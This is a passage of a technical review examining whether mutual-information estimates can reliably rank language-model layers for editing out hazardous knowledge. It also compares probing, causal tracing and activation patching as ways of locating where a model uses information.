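A straight line in step 3 doesn't prove that the estimate is good either. GAN-DIME's result from 256 pairs passed the original test for straightness even though it missed almost three quarters of the information. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore added a check for points that fall consistently on one side of the line. They acknowledge that a critic of the wrong type can still give a straight line when the estimate is wrong.

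*FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with a network that gradually transforms real pairs into shuffled ones, and calculates MI from how much the transformation stretches or compresses space. The paper reports tests on high-dimensional data with high MI. *NMINE* (2026) estimates MI relative to the variables' own entropies. It beats a nearest-neighbour method, but its main tests use Gaussian data with at most eight dimensions.

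Experiments with photographs give some idea of what to expect from activations. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired noisy CIFAR images of the same class, each made up of 3,072 numbers. When they trained the whole estimator from scratch, the estimate was still rising at about 100,000 pairs. When they first passed the images through a network already trained to recognize the classes, the estimate settled quickly, at about 3 bits for ten classes. A language model's activations also come from a trained network, which may help in the same way. But the image network had learned the same classes that the paired images shared, whereas what a virology paper and a Wikipedia article share may be spread over hundreds of dimensions. An editor would have to test for that before trusting the estimate.

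## Whether a ranking of layers survives estimation error

An editor choosing a layer only needs to know that the MI is lower at, say, layer 7 than elsewhere, not its exact value. If an estimator adds 3 nats to every layer's score, or doubles every score, the order of the layers stays the same. Song and Ermon make the general point that an estimator off by a constant factor would still be useful, however biased it is. This argument is the best defence of the second premise, because the ranking may be right even if the estimates are inaccurate.

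To see when the defence works, split the estimate at layer $\ell$ into three parts:

$$\hat I_\ell = I_\ell + b_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

Here $I_\ell$ is the true MI, $b_\ell$ is the bias and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the random error. A bias that is equal at every layer cancels out when layers are compared. Two layers swap ranks when the difference in their combined errors is larger than the true difference in MI and has the opposite sign. The defence therefore holds if the bias depends only on things that all layers share, such as the texts and the sample size, but not if it depends on something that varies between layers, such as the number of dimensions.

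Steck (2012) showed in *Ranking by Dependence* that ranking variables by estimated MI can fail even in very simple cases. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two variables, one with two categories and one with three, neither of which is related to a yes/no label. It scores them by Gini gain, a measure related to MI that is used to build decision trees. With 100 data points, the three-category variable scores higher 70% of the time, when a fair method would put it first 50% of the time, because an extra category makes chance patterns more likely.

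Neural networks can show the same problem. The impossible rise in estimated mutual information with depth that Lee and Rhee found in an image network happened in steps, where the size of the layer's output changed, whichever estimator they used. An error that varies with the layer's format doesn't cancel when layers are compared. But output size can't be the whole explanation, since resizing the input images hardly affected the estimates.

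### Kernel density estimates with no dependence at all

One can calculate the bias of FALCON's type of estimator in a simple case. Suppose the forget-set and retain-set vectors are independent, so the true MI is zero. Each set contains $N$ vectors with $d$ dimensions, and every coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. The estimator uses a single bandwidth from Scott's rule in all directions and evaluates each density at the sample points it was built from.

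1. In many dimensions, random points lie far apart. With $N$ = 1,000 and $d$ = 20, two points are typically 6.3 units apart, while the bandwidth is 0.75. At any sample point, the bump centred on that point therefore supplies nearly all of the estimated density. The other 999 bumps together add less than a thousandth as much on average.
2. The estimated density at every sample point is then the height of one bump divided by $N$, which is $1/(N h^d (2\pi)^{d/2})$.
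3. The entropy estimate is the average of minus the logarithm of this density. Substituting $h = N^{-1/(d+4)}$ gives

$$\hat H(F) = \hat H(R) = \frac{4 \ln N}{d+4} + \frac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

4. The joint vectors have $2d$ dimensions, so $\hat H(F,R)$ is the same expression with $2d$ in place of $d$.
5. The terms in $2\pi$ cancel in the MI, which leaves

$$\hat I \approx \frac{8\ln N}{d+4} - \frac{4 \ln N}{2d+4} = \ln N \times \frac{6d+8}{(d+2)(d+4)}$$

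With 1,000 samples, the estimate is 1.67 nats for 20 dimensions and 0.40 nats for 100. FALCON selects the layer with the lowest score, so here it would select the one with the most dimensions, even though the two sets are unrelated at every layer.

The formula contains only $N$ and $d$, so the estimate doesn't respond to dependence between the forget-set and retain-set vectors. If every retain-set vector were an exact copy of its forget-set partner, the true MI would be infinite, but the estimate for 20 dimensions would still be 1.67 nats. More data wouldn't help, because in 20 dimensions each point's own bump would still dominate even with a trillion samples.

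Real activations are less extreme than this. Their variance is concentrated in a few directions, so many points lie closer together relative to the bandwidth, and the estimator can pick up some real structure. A program that leaves out each point's own bump, or evaluates the densities on fresh samples, would make different errors. Hu and colleagues give the bandwidth rule but do not say where they evaluate the densities.

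The bias arises because the separate and joint entropies use different bandwidths. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (Holmes and Nemenman, 2019) describes the same difficulty for methods based on distances between neighbouring points. If each entropy has its own neighbourhood size, the biases probably won't cancel, so the standard method uses matching neighbourhoods for all of them. Using one bandwidth for all three entropies in the calculation above makes the estimate $\ln N$, or 6.9 nats, whatever the dimension. The bias is then the same for every layer, as the defence requires, but the score contains nothing else, so all the layers tie.

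### A Gaussian estimator with the opposite bias

A simpler estimator assumes that the activations are Gaussian, measures their covariances in the sample and puts these into the exact formula for Gaussian MI. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information* (2015) gives the average result, for vectors of $d_1$ and $d_2$ dimensions, as approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat I] \approx I + \frac{d_1 d_2}{2N}$$

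In a finite sample, the correlation between two unrelated coordinates is almost never exactly zero. Each of the $d_1 d_2$ pairs of coordinates adds $1/(2N)$ nats to the estimate on average. With 1,000 samples, the bias is 5 nats for two independent 100-dimensional vectors and 0.2 nats for two independent 20-dimensional vectors.

This bias grows with dimension, whereas the kernel bias shrinks. Some kernel density programs combine the two, because they stretch each bump to match the covariance of the data. Under the assumptions above, their estimate is the sum of the kernel and Gaussian values. The table shows approximate estimates in nats for 1,000 samples when the true MI is zero:

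| Dimensions in each set | Kernel density, one bandwidth | Gaussian | Kernel density, stretched bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 5.00 | 5.40 |

If these were four layers of one model, an editor looking for the lowest score would choose a different layer with each program: the 100-dimensional layer with the first, the 20-dimensional layer with the second and the 30-dimensional layer with the third. A Gaussian estimator at least has a known bias that one can subtract. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) applies such a correction and finds that it brings estimates closer to the truth even with small samples.

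### How many dimensions each layer keeps

These biases would cancel if every layer had the same number of dimensions, but FALCON keeps as many principal components as it takes to cover 95% of the variance, and that number can differ greatly between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first component accounts for 5% of the variance at the token embeddings, 93% at layers 3 to 5 and 45% at layer 10. The shares of the first two components imply that covering 95% takes at least 22 components at the embeddings, and probably far more, while as few as four might be enough at layer 3.

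*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) examined a model with a different pattern, in which early layers spread their variance over more dimensions than later ones. With a single bandwidth, the kernel bias would then give early layers the lowest scores. Hu and colleagues also found the lowest scores in the early layers of their three larger models.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured intrinsic dimension in six models. This is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near any one point. It rose through the early layers to a peak of about 19 to 22, then fell towards the end. A score that falls as dimension rises would therefore form a valley across the layers. FALCON's scores for the 16-layer Llama model have this shape, with the lowest score at layer 3 and the highest at the last layer.

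The resemblance is only suggestive. Intrinsic dimension differs from the number of components that PCA keeps, and Pythia's middle layers would behave in the opposite way. The quickest check would be to list the number of components kept at each layer beside the MI scores. If both columns ranked the layers in the same order, or in exactly reversed order, dimension would be the first explanation to investigate.

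### One of 32 layers always looks best

Suppose the estimator has no bias and all 32 layers of a model have the same true MI. The estimates still differ because each comes from a finite sample. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest and lowest estimates will be about 4.1 standard errors apart on average, and the lowest will be about 2.1 standard errors below the truth. With a standard error of 0.2 nats, the profile would span about 0.8 nats and have an obvious minimum caused only by sampling error.

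A real difference has to be fairly large to stand out from 32 candidates. Suppose one layer truly has the lowest MI and the other 31 are tied:

| How far the best layer lies below the rest | Chance that it gets the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 17% |
| 2 standard errors | 48% |
| 3 standard errors | 80% |

The assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic, though, because an editor runs the same texts through every layer. If the sample contains unusually similar texts, the scores at all layers will probably rise together. These shared errors cancel when layers are compared, as a shared bias does. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.9, the expected spread would fall from 4.1 standard errors to 1.3. To judge a ranking, an editor therefore needs the standard error of the difference between two layers' scores on the same texts, not the standard error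 of one layer's score.

### Layers crowded near the ceiling

When a label is easy to predict, label MI is close to its maximum at many layers. For a yes/no label with equal numbers of each answer, the maximum is 1 bit. If a probe is right 98% of the time at one layer and 99% at another, Fano's inequality implies that label MI is at least 0.86 bits at the first layer and 0.92 bits at the second.

A gap of 0.06 bits does not reliably rank two layers if each probe had its own 500 test texts. The gap comes from one probe making ten mistakes and the other five, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. The standard error of that difference is 0.77 percentage points, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take about 1,200 test texts for each layer.

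Testing both probes on the same 500 texts helps a little. The evidence for a difference is strongest if the better probe's five mistakes are all among the other's ten. The probes then disagree on five texts, and the better one is right on all five. If two equally good probes disagreed on five texts, one of them would be right on all five one time in 16.

Both figures are also lower bounds, so the true MI could be higher at the first layer than at the second. A lower bound of 0.86 bits allows a true value anywhere up to the maximum of 1 bit.

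A ceiling shrinks the gaps between layers until they are smaller than the noise, though it doesn't reverse the layers' order. InfoNCE has the same effect on estimates of MI between activations once they approach the logarithm of the batch size. When MI is measured with labels, the remedy is to use a harder classification task, such as distinguishing hazardous text from introductory virology, because probes at different layers would probably differ more on it.

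### FALCON's stability test

Hu and colleagues checked whether their choice of layer depends on the sample by running the selection on the Llama model with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of their TOFU sample. Layer 3 had the lowest score every time, and they concluded that the selection is stable.

This is good evidence that the ranking is not pure noise. If 16 layers were tied and the five runs were independent, the chance of all five giving the same layer would be 1 in 65,536. The true chance is higher because the runs must share texts, since the last one used the whole sample. Hu and colleagues' normalized profile across all the layers also looks too orderly for independent noise. It falls from 0.78 at layer 0, the first layer, to 0.00 at layer 3, stays below 0.25 up to layer 8 and then climbs to 1.00 at layer 15.

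The lowest-scoring layers are much closer together than the profile's overall shape suggests. Layer 3 scored 0, layer 6 scored 0.05 and layer 5 scored 0.07. Since the scores run from exactly 0 to 1, Hu and colleagues evidently subtracted the lowest value and divided by the range, which removes the units. The gap between layers 3 and 6 would be 0.5 nats if the original scores ranged over 10 nats, but only 0.005 nats if they ranged over 0.1. The profile has no error bars and no baseline from shuffled data, so readers can't compare the gap with the estimation error.

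The bigger weakness is that a stable bias would pass this test. In the kernel calculation, each layer's score is $\ln N$ multiplied by a factor that depends only on its dimension. Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 100 multiplies every score by two thirds, so the order stays the same, and so do the normalized values. The Gaussian bias would pass as well, because the same cut multiplies it by ten at every layer. (The number of components that PCA keeps could change somewhat with the sample, which would disturb this pattern a little.)

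Biased estimates can also agree closely with each other. According to the sampling distribution in *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information*, the Gaussian estimate for two independent 100-dimensional vectors and 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.07 nats. Nearly every new set of 1,000 samples would give an estimate of about 5 nats, though the true value is zero.

The same five runs could have provided a better test. The true MI doesn't depend on the number of texts sampled, so Holmes and Nemenman take it as a warning of bias when the estimate drifts with sample size, provided the drift is much larger than the random scatter. As the sample grew from 10% to 100% of its full size, the kernel bias in 20 dimensions would rise by 0.56 nats, while the Gaussian bias would fall by 90%. Hu and colleagues list the top-ranked layer for each sample size but not the scores, so readers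 can't check for a drift.

One can sometimes correct the estimate by extrapolating it to an infinite sample size, as Abdelaleem and colleagues and *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* do. This works when the bias is proportional to $1/N$, as it is for the Gaussian estimator. The kernel estimator's bias grows with $\ln N$ and has no finite limit, so the editor would have to report failure.

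### Calibrating an MI profile

The most direct check for a stable bias is to shuffle the pairings and repeat the whole procedure at every layer, perhaps 100 times. Averaging the results gives a second profile, which shows what the estimator returns when the paired variables are independent. If that profile is also lowest at layer 3, bias alone could explain why layer 3 was originally chosen.

Subtracting the shuffled profile would remove the 5 nats in the Gaussian example. In the kernel example, it would leave zero at every layer, even for vectors that are exact copies of each other. The editor would then learn that the estimator detects nothing.

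Shuffling is more useful for detecting bias than for correcting a ranking. Romano and colleagues tested such corrections on squared correlations estimated from 20 to 100 points. Subtracting the average under independence did not make the ranking fair. Also dividing by the spread under independence made it fair when the true correlation was zero, but not when it was above zero, which is the case that matters to someone editing a network. Holmes and Nemenman warn that shuffling a finite sample may not remove every dependence when the variables are projections of much larger ones, as PCA components are.

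Using an untrained copy of the model as a baseline could hide bias that depends on dimension. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in randomly initialized versions of Pythia-160M, the first principal component held only about 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer. PCA would probably keep a similar number of components at each layer, so the bias would hardly appear in the untrained profile but would remain in the trained one.

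An editor can also remove the difference in dimension by keeping the same number of components at every layer, but the layers then keep different shares of their variance. In Pythia, 20 components would hold at most 89% of the variance at the embeddings but more than 93% at layer 3. It makes sense to try several numbers, such as 10, 20 and 50, to see whether the same layer ranks first each time, and to check the bandwidth in a similar way. Abdelaleem and colleagues describe choosing the bandwidth by how well the estimated density predicts held-out data. The held-out points have no bumps of their own in that density, so a bandwidth can't score well just because each point sits under its own bump.

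To judge whether one layer really ranks above another, an editor needs an interval for each layer's rank. The bootstrap, which would build these intervals by repeating the estimate on samples drawn from the data with replacement, fails here for two reasons.

Bootstrapping draws points with replacement, which creates duplicates that some MI estimators mistake for strong dependence. Holmes and Nemenman show this with 200 points from a distribution whose true MI is 0.32 bits. Twenty fresh samples gave 0.32 ± 0.12 bits with a nearest-neighbour estimator, but bootstrapping a single sample gave 1.32 ± 0.21. They recommend splitting the data into non-overlapping subsets of several sizes, measuring how much the estimates vary at each size, and estimating the full sample's error from the fact that the variance falls as $1/N$.

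The other reason is that the bootstrap can be unreliable for ranks. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) proves that the standard bootstrap generally gets the distribution of an estimated rank wrong when there are ties. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) found that bootstrap intervals for ranks tend to be too short when the differences are small, and advises against them. Neighbouring layers of a network are likely to be nearly tied, so an editor who used these intervals would be overconfident about which layer is best.

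*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) describes an approach that remains valid with ties. It computes confidence intervals for the differences between categories, wide enough that all of them hold at once, and derives the possible ranks from those intervals. Suppose that layer 7 of a 32-layer model has the lowest estimate, and that the intervals for how far other layers exceed it are entirely above zero for 27 layers but include zero for the remaining four. Layer 7 then ranks somewhere between first and fifth lowest. The differences would have to be computed on non-overlapping subsets of the texts, with each subset run through all the layers so that errors common to the layers cancel.

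Rank intervals account for noise but can't reveal bias. The strongest check for bias is to run the estimator on activations whose MI is known, and Lee and Rhee's coin-toss construction would adapt well to this. The coin would choose between biology and cybersecurity, and each pair would consist of the activations of two different texts on the chosen topic, recorded at every layer. The editor would need as many pairs as the real measurement used.

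The true MI is exactly 1 bit at every layer where the activations reveal the topic without error, so the true profile across those layers is flat and any valley in the estimates is an error. The test uses the real model's activations, so it includes each layer's actual dimensions, spread and clustering. It covers only small amounts of MI unless the editor joins several pairs end to end.

An editor could also plant half a bit at one layer, by switching some of the topics there, and a full bit at the others, then count how often the estimator ranks the half-bit layer lowest. This would measure the ranking's error rate directly. The test might well show that MI can narrow 16 layers to three, such as layers 3, 5 and 6 of the Llama model, but not to one. An editor could still use that shortlist by making the edit at each of the three layers and comparing the results.

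## Causal tracing and activation patching compared with mutual information

The third premise of the case for MI-guided editing is that the model uses the information at the chosen layer when it answers. Even a perfect MI estimate can't establish this, because MI depends only on how activations and labels vary together, which is the same whether or not any later layer uses the activation. Testing the premise requires changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes.

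### Controls for probes

A probe can score well because it has learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word.

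| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the nonlinear one learns nonsense almost as well as grammar.

The control also changed the order of the layers. On real tags, the linear probe was slightly more accurate at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), so an editor ranking layers by accuracy alone would have chosen the first. But the difference in accuracy between real and random tags was larger at the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorizing is easier at the first layer because a probe can more easily recognize individual words there.

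A probe for "hazardous" could memorize the names of dangerous pathogens in the same way. An editor could check this by labeling pathogens "hazardous" or "harmless" at random and retraining the probe. If the probe learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy would be little evidence about the model.

A bigger problem is that a probe for hazardous topics could pass this control and still do equally well on a model that was never trained on virology and can't supply the answers, because the prompt already reveals its topic and style. To look for the answer itself, the editor would have to use the answer as the label, compare questions with the same topic and style, and test the probe on viruses it wasn't trained on. Success would suggest that the activation contains the answer, but the model might not use it.

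### Removing a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered final-layer vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

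| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the most common label (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any property was removed. A probe could find phrase starts fairly well, yet erasing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six data points are too few to establish whether the two are related.

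These tests left the word to be predicted visible, but BERT was trained mostly to predict hidden words. When the word was hidden, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Erasing random directions instead lowered it by 0.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. So BERT uses phrase boundaries somewhat at its last layer, and may use them more in earlier layers.

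The erasing method also has faults. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with more precise erasers. In two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than the original method did, so the original method failed the control, while the newer methods passed it. Linear erasure also misses anything that a linear probe can't read. Elazar and colleagues' reasoning that a model can't use information if a probe for it does no better than chance holds only if the rest of the model is as limited as the probe. In the earlier table of chemical elements, a linear probe did no better than chance before the MLP, but the MLP still used the information.

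In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran probes and interventions on the same models. Their transformers had only two layers with one attention head each, and learned to close nested brackets in the right order. To choose the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

Probes could decode nesting depth from the activations, but deleting the depth directions didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

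When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the depth and distance directions helped steer it, so it would be too strong to conclude that the models ignored depth. Even in a network this small, whether depth appeared to matter depended on where they intervened.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three kinds of run:

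1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves every activation and records the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Noised run.** The researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the usual variation between token vectors, so the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
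3. **Restored run.** The researcher repeats the noised run but puts back one clean activation, at one layer and token position. The later layers then compute as usual. This run is repeated for every layer and position.

If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}$$

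In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a trace of a similar prompt starts with a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle". Noise reduces this to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.300 (an invented figure), its indirect effect would be 0.299, about a third of the total.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because they are so close to the answer.

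Meng and colleagues then held the MLPs at the subject's last token in their noised state while restoring the residual stream. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped much, which suggests that those layers affect the answer through later MLPs. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

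Tracing can single out layer 15 because it measures how much the model's answer depends on the activation there. The exact mutual information between the full state and the answer is the same at every layer, so it would not distinguish layer 15 from the others.

### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching is the general technique of copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. The two runs usually use different real prompts, rather than one prompt with and without noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one MLP's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that output affects which city the model names.

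The choice of second prompt determines what a researcher can find. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show where it represents which attribute to recall. Patching doesn't reveal components that have the same activations on both prompts, even if the model relies on them heavily.

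Researchers can patch in two directions:

- **Denoising** copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. It tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Causal tracing is denoising with random noise as the corruption.
- **Noising** copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. It tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer. Ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average, tests something similar.

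An activation can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. For example, if an answer requires two components together, noising either one destroys the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted.

### The fast approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model, and a researcher would want to test many prompts. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all the effects together by treating the model as if it responded in a straight line:

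$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the run under study, $a'$ is its replacement, and $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient, which measures how the output score $M$ changes with small changes in $a$. Two forward passes compute the activations, and one backward pass computes all the gradients.

The gradient estimate fails when the score changes nonlinearly. Suppose the score is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which is nearly flat when $a$ is far from zero, and patching changes $a$ from 10 to −10. The true effect is almost −1, because the score falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The gradient at 10 is only 0.000045, so the estimate is −0.0009. Kramár and colleagues found that attention often causes this kind of error. A component's positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, and a small error in estimating one of them then hides the component.

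Attribution patching estimates have large errors on factual recall, the kind of task that most resembles recalling hazardous facts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with exact patching for the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, and between 42% and 69% on factual recall. Correcting for curvature reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

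Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) had more success with facts in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patched some prompts exactly, measured how far attribution patching was usually off for each attention head, and subtracted that error on new prompts. This reduced the error in estimates of the heads' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Someone editing the model could use the corrected estimates to shortlist components and then patch those exactly.

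### A toy model

MI and patching can give different results, as a hypothetical network with a one-bit answer shows. The network answers 1 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest. In the tests below, it answers 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted prompt.

In the first version, two components each hold a copy of the answer, but the output depends on only one of them. Each copy has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. Overwriting the unused copy doesn't change the output, so its patching effect is zero.

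In the second version, the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Noising one copy leaves the other at 1, so the answer stays the same. Someone who ablated the copies one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both changes the answer to 0. Denoising finds both copies, because restoring either one changes the corrupted run's answer to 1.

In the third version, the answer is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is 1 (exclusive or, XOR). Like the two numbers in the earlier table of elements, each bit alone has zero MI with the answer, though the pair together has 1 bit of MI with it. Patching finds both bits, but it needs at least two pairs of prompts, because two prompts with different answers always differ in exactly one of the bits, and patching the bit they share has no effect.

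| Component | MI with the answer | Noising it alone | Denoising it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread copy | 1 bit | No effect | No effect |
| Either of two backup copies | 1 bit | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Either bit of an XOR | 0 bits | Changes the answer | Restores the answer |

The results for the backup copies depend on which prompt counts as clean. If the clean answer were 0, noising would find the copies and denoising would miss them. Running both noising and denoising, and swapping the prompts, is therefore safer.

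MI has an advantage in the second version because it detects both copies, while ablating them one at a time detects neither. This matters when the goal is to remove every copy.

### Dependence on the corruption and the metric

Activation patching can give different results for the same model depending on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated Meng and colleagues' search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as when they replaced the subject with another real one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With the replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable.

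Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text. In GPT-2 small, random noise made one attention head appear to harm the model's performance on a task, although earlier work had shown that it helps. They recommend real replacements because these keep the model closer to its normal behaviour, but they don't dismiss all noise-based results. On some arithmetic tasks, real replacements also gave the sharper peak.

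The results also depend on how the output is measured. Using the probability of the right answer can miss components that make that answer less likely, so Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a specific wrong one.

Tracing MLPs one layer at a time often gives weak effects, so researchers commonly restore a window of several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda used windows of five layers and found more pronounced peaks than they got by summing single-layer effects. But a window makes the location less precise. The Space Needle trace in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* restored ten adjacent layers at a time, so even a clear peak would leave someone editing the model with about ten layers to choose from.

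### Self-repair

The backup copies in the toy model have counterparts in real networks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model. In one example, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer, partly compensating for the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation in several models and across ordinary training text, but describes it as imperfect and noisy. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that the compensation McGrath and colleagues measured was about 70%, which would leave about 30% of a component's effect visible.

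Self-repair can hide how much ablated components contribute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads supply the name "Mary". Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over.

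Some backup components do nothing until the main component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. No score based only on those measurements can then distinguish the two, so denoising in the intact model isn't guaranteed to find every backup.

Their solution is to ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and to rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher must already know which main heads to remove.

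*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in a simplified network, without further assumptions, the effect of patching a component puts no limit on the effect of ablating it, or the reverse. If several components can each supply the answer, patching any one of them has a large effect, but removing it has little. A strong patching effect therefore doesn't establish that deleting the component will remove the knowledge.

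### Misleading subspace patches

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of an activation, hoping to isolate a single feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that this can create an illusion.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, and a positive value would push the output towards yes, but in practice it is always 0. The component therefore outputs (1, 0) for yes and (−1, 0) for no, and has no influence on the answer.

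Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together, from a yes run into a no run. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0), giving (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output moves towards yes. The patch works only by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, but the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model represents the answer along this direction. Patching the whole component exposes the mistake, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) doesn't change the output.

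This check can also reject real findings. Suppose both numbers carry the answer, and later layers add the first and subtract the second. Patching the whole component has no effect because the two contributions cancel, yet each number influences the output. A gap between the two kinds of patch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove an illusion.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports an example of this gap from patching single directions, found by probes, in models answering multiple-choice questions. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, these patches reproduced the expected behaviour much better than whole-vector patches. The test had reordered the answer options, so a whole-vector patch would also have copied unrelated content, which could explain the difference without any illusion.

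### Where information passes and where weights store it

Patching changes activations, so it can't show directly which weights store a fact. Suppose the MLP at layer 6 retrieves a fact and layers 7 to 14 leave it untouched in the residual stream. Restoring the clean stream after any of layers 6 to 14 restores the answer, even though only layer 6 retrieved the fact. A strong effect at layer 10 shows that the information passes through that layer.

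The point where the effect first appears is more informative. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, patching at the closing bracket restored none of the right answers before the second layer's attention and all of them at every point after it. This jump locates the attention step that retrieves the matching bracket. The later points only carry the result forward.

Patching one MLP's output instead of the whole residual stream excludes what earlier layers wrote directly to the stream, but not their influence on that MLP. In a denoising test, the copied output comes from a clean run in which the earlier layers worked normally, so the MLP might have looked up the fact or reworked something an earlier layer found.

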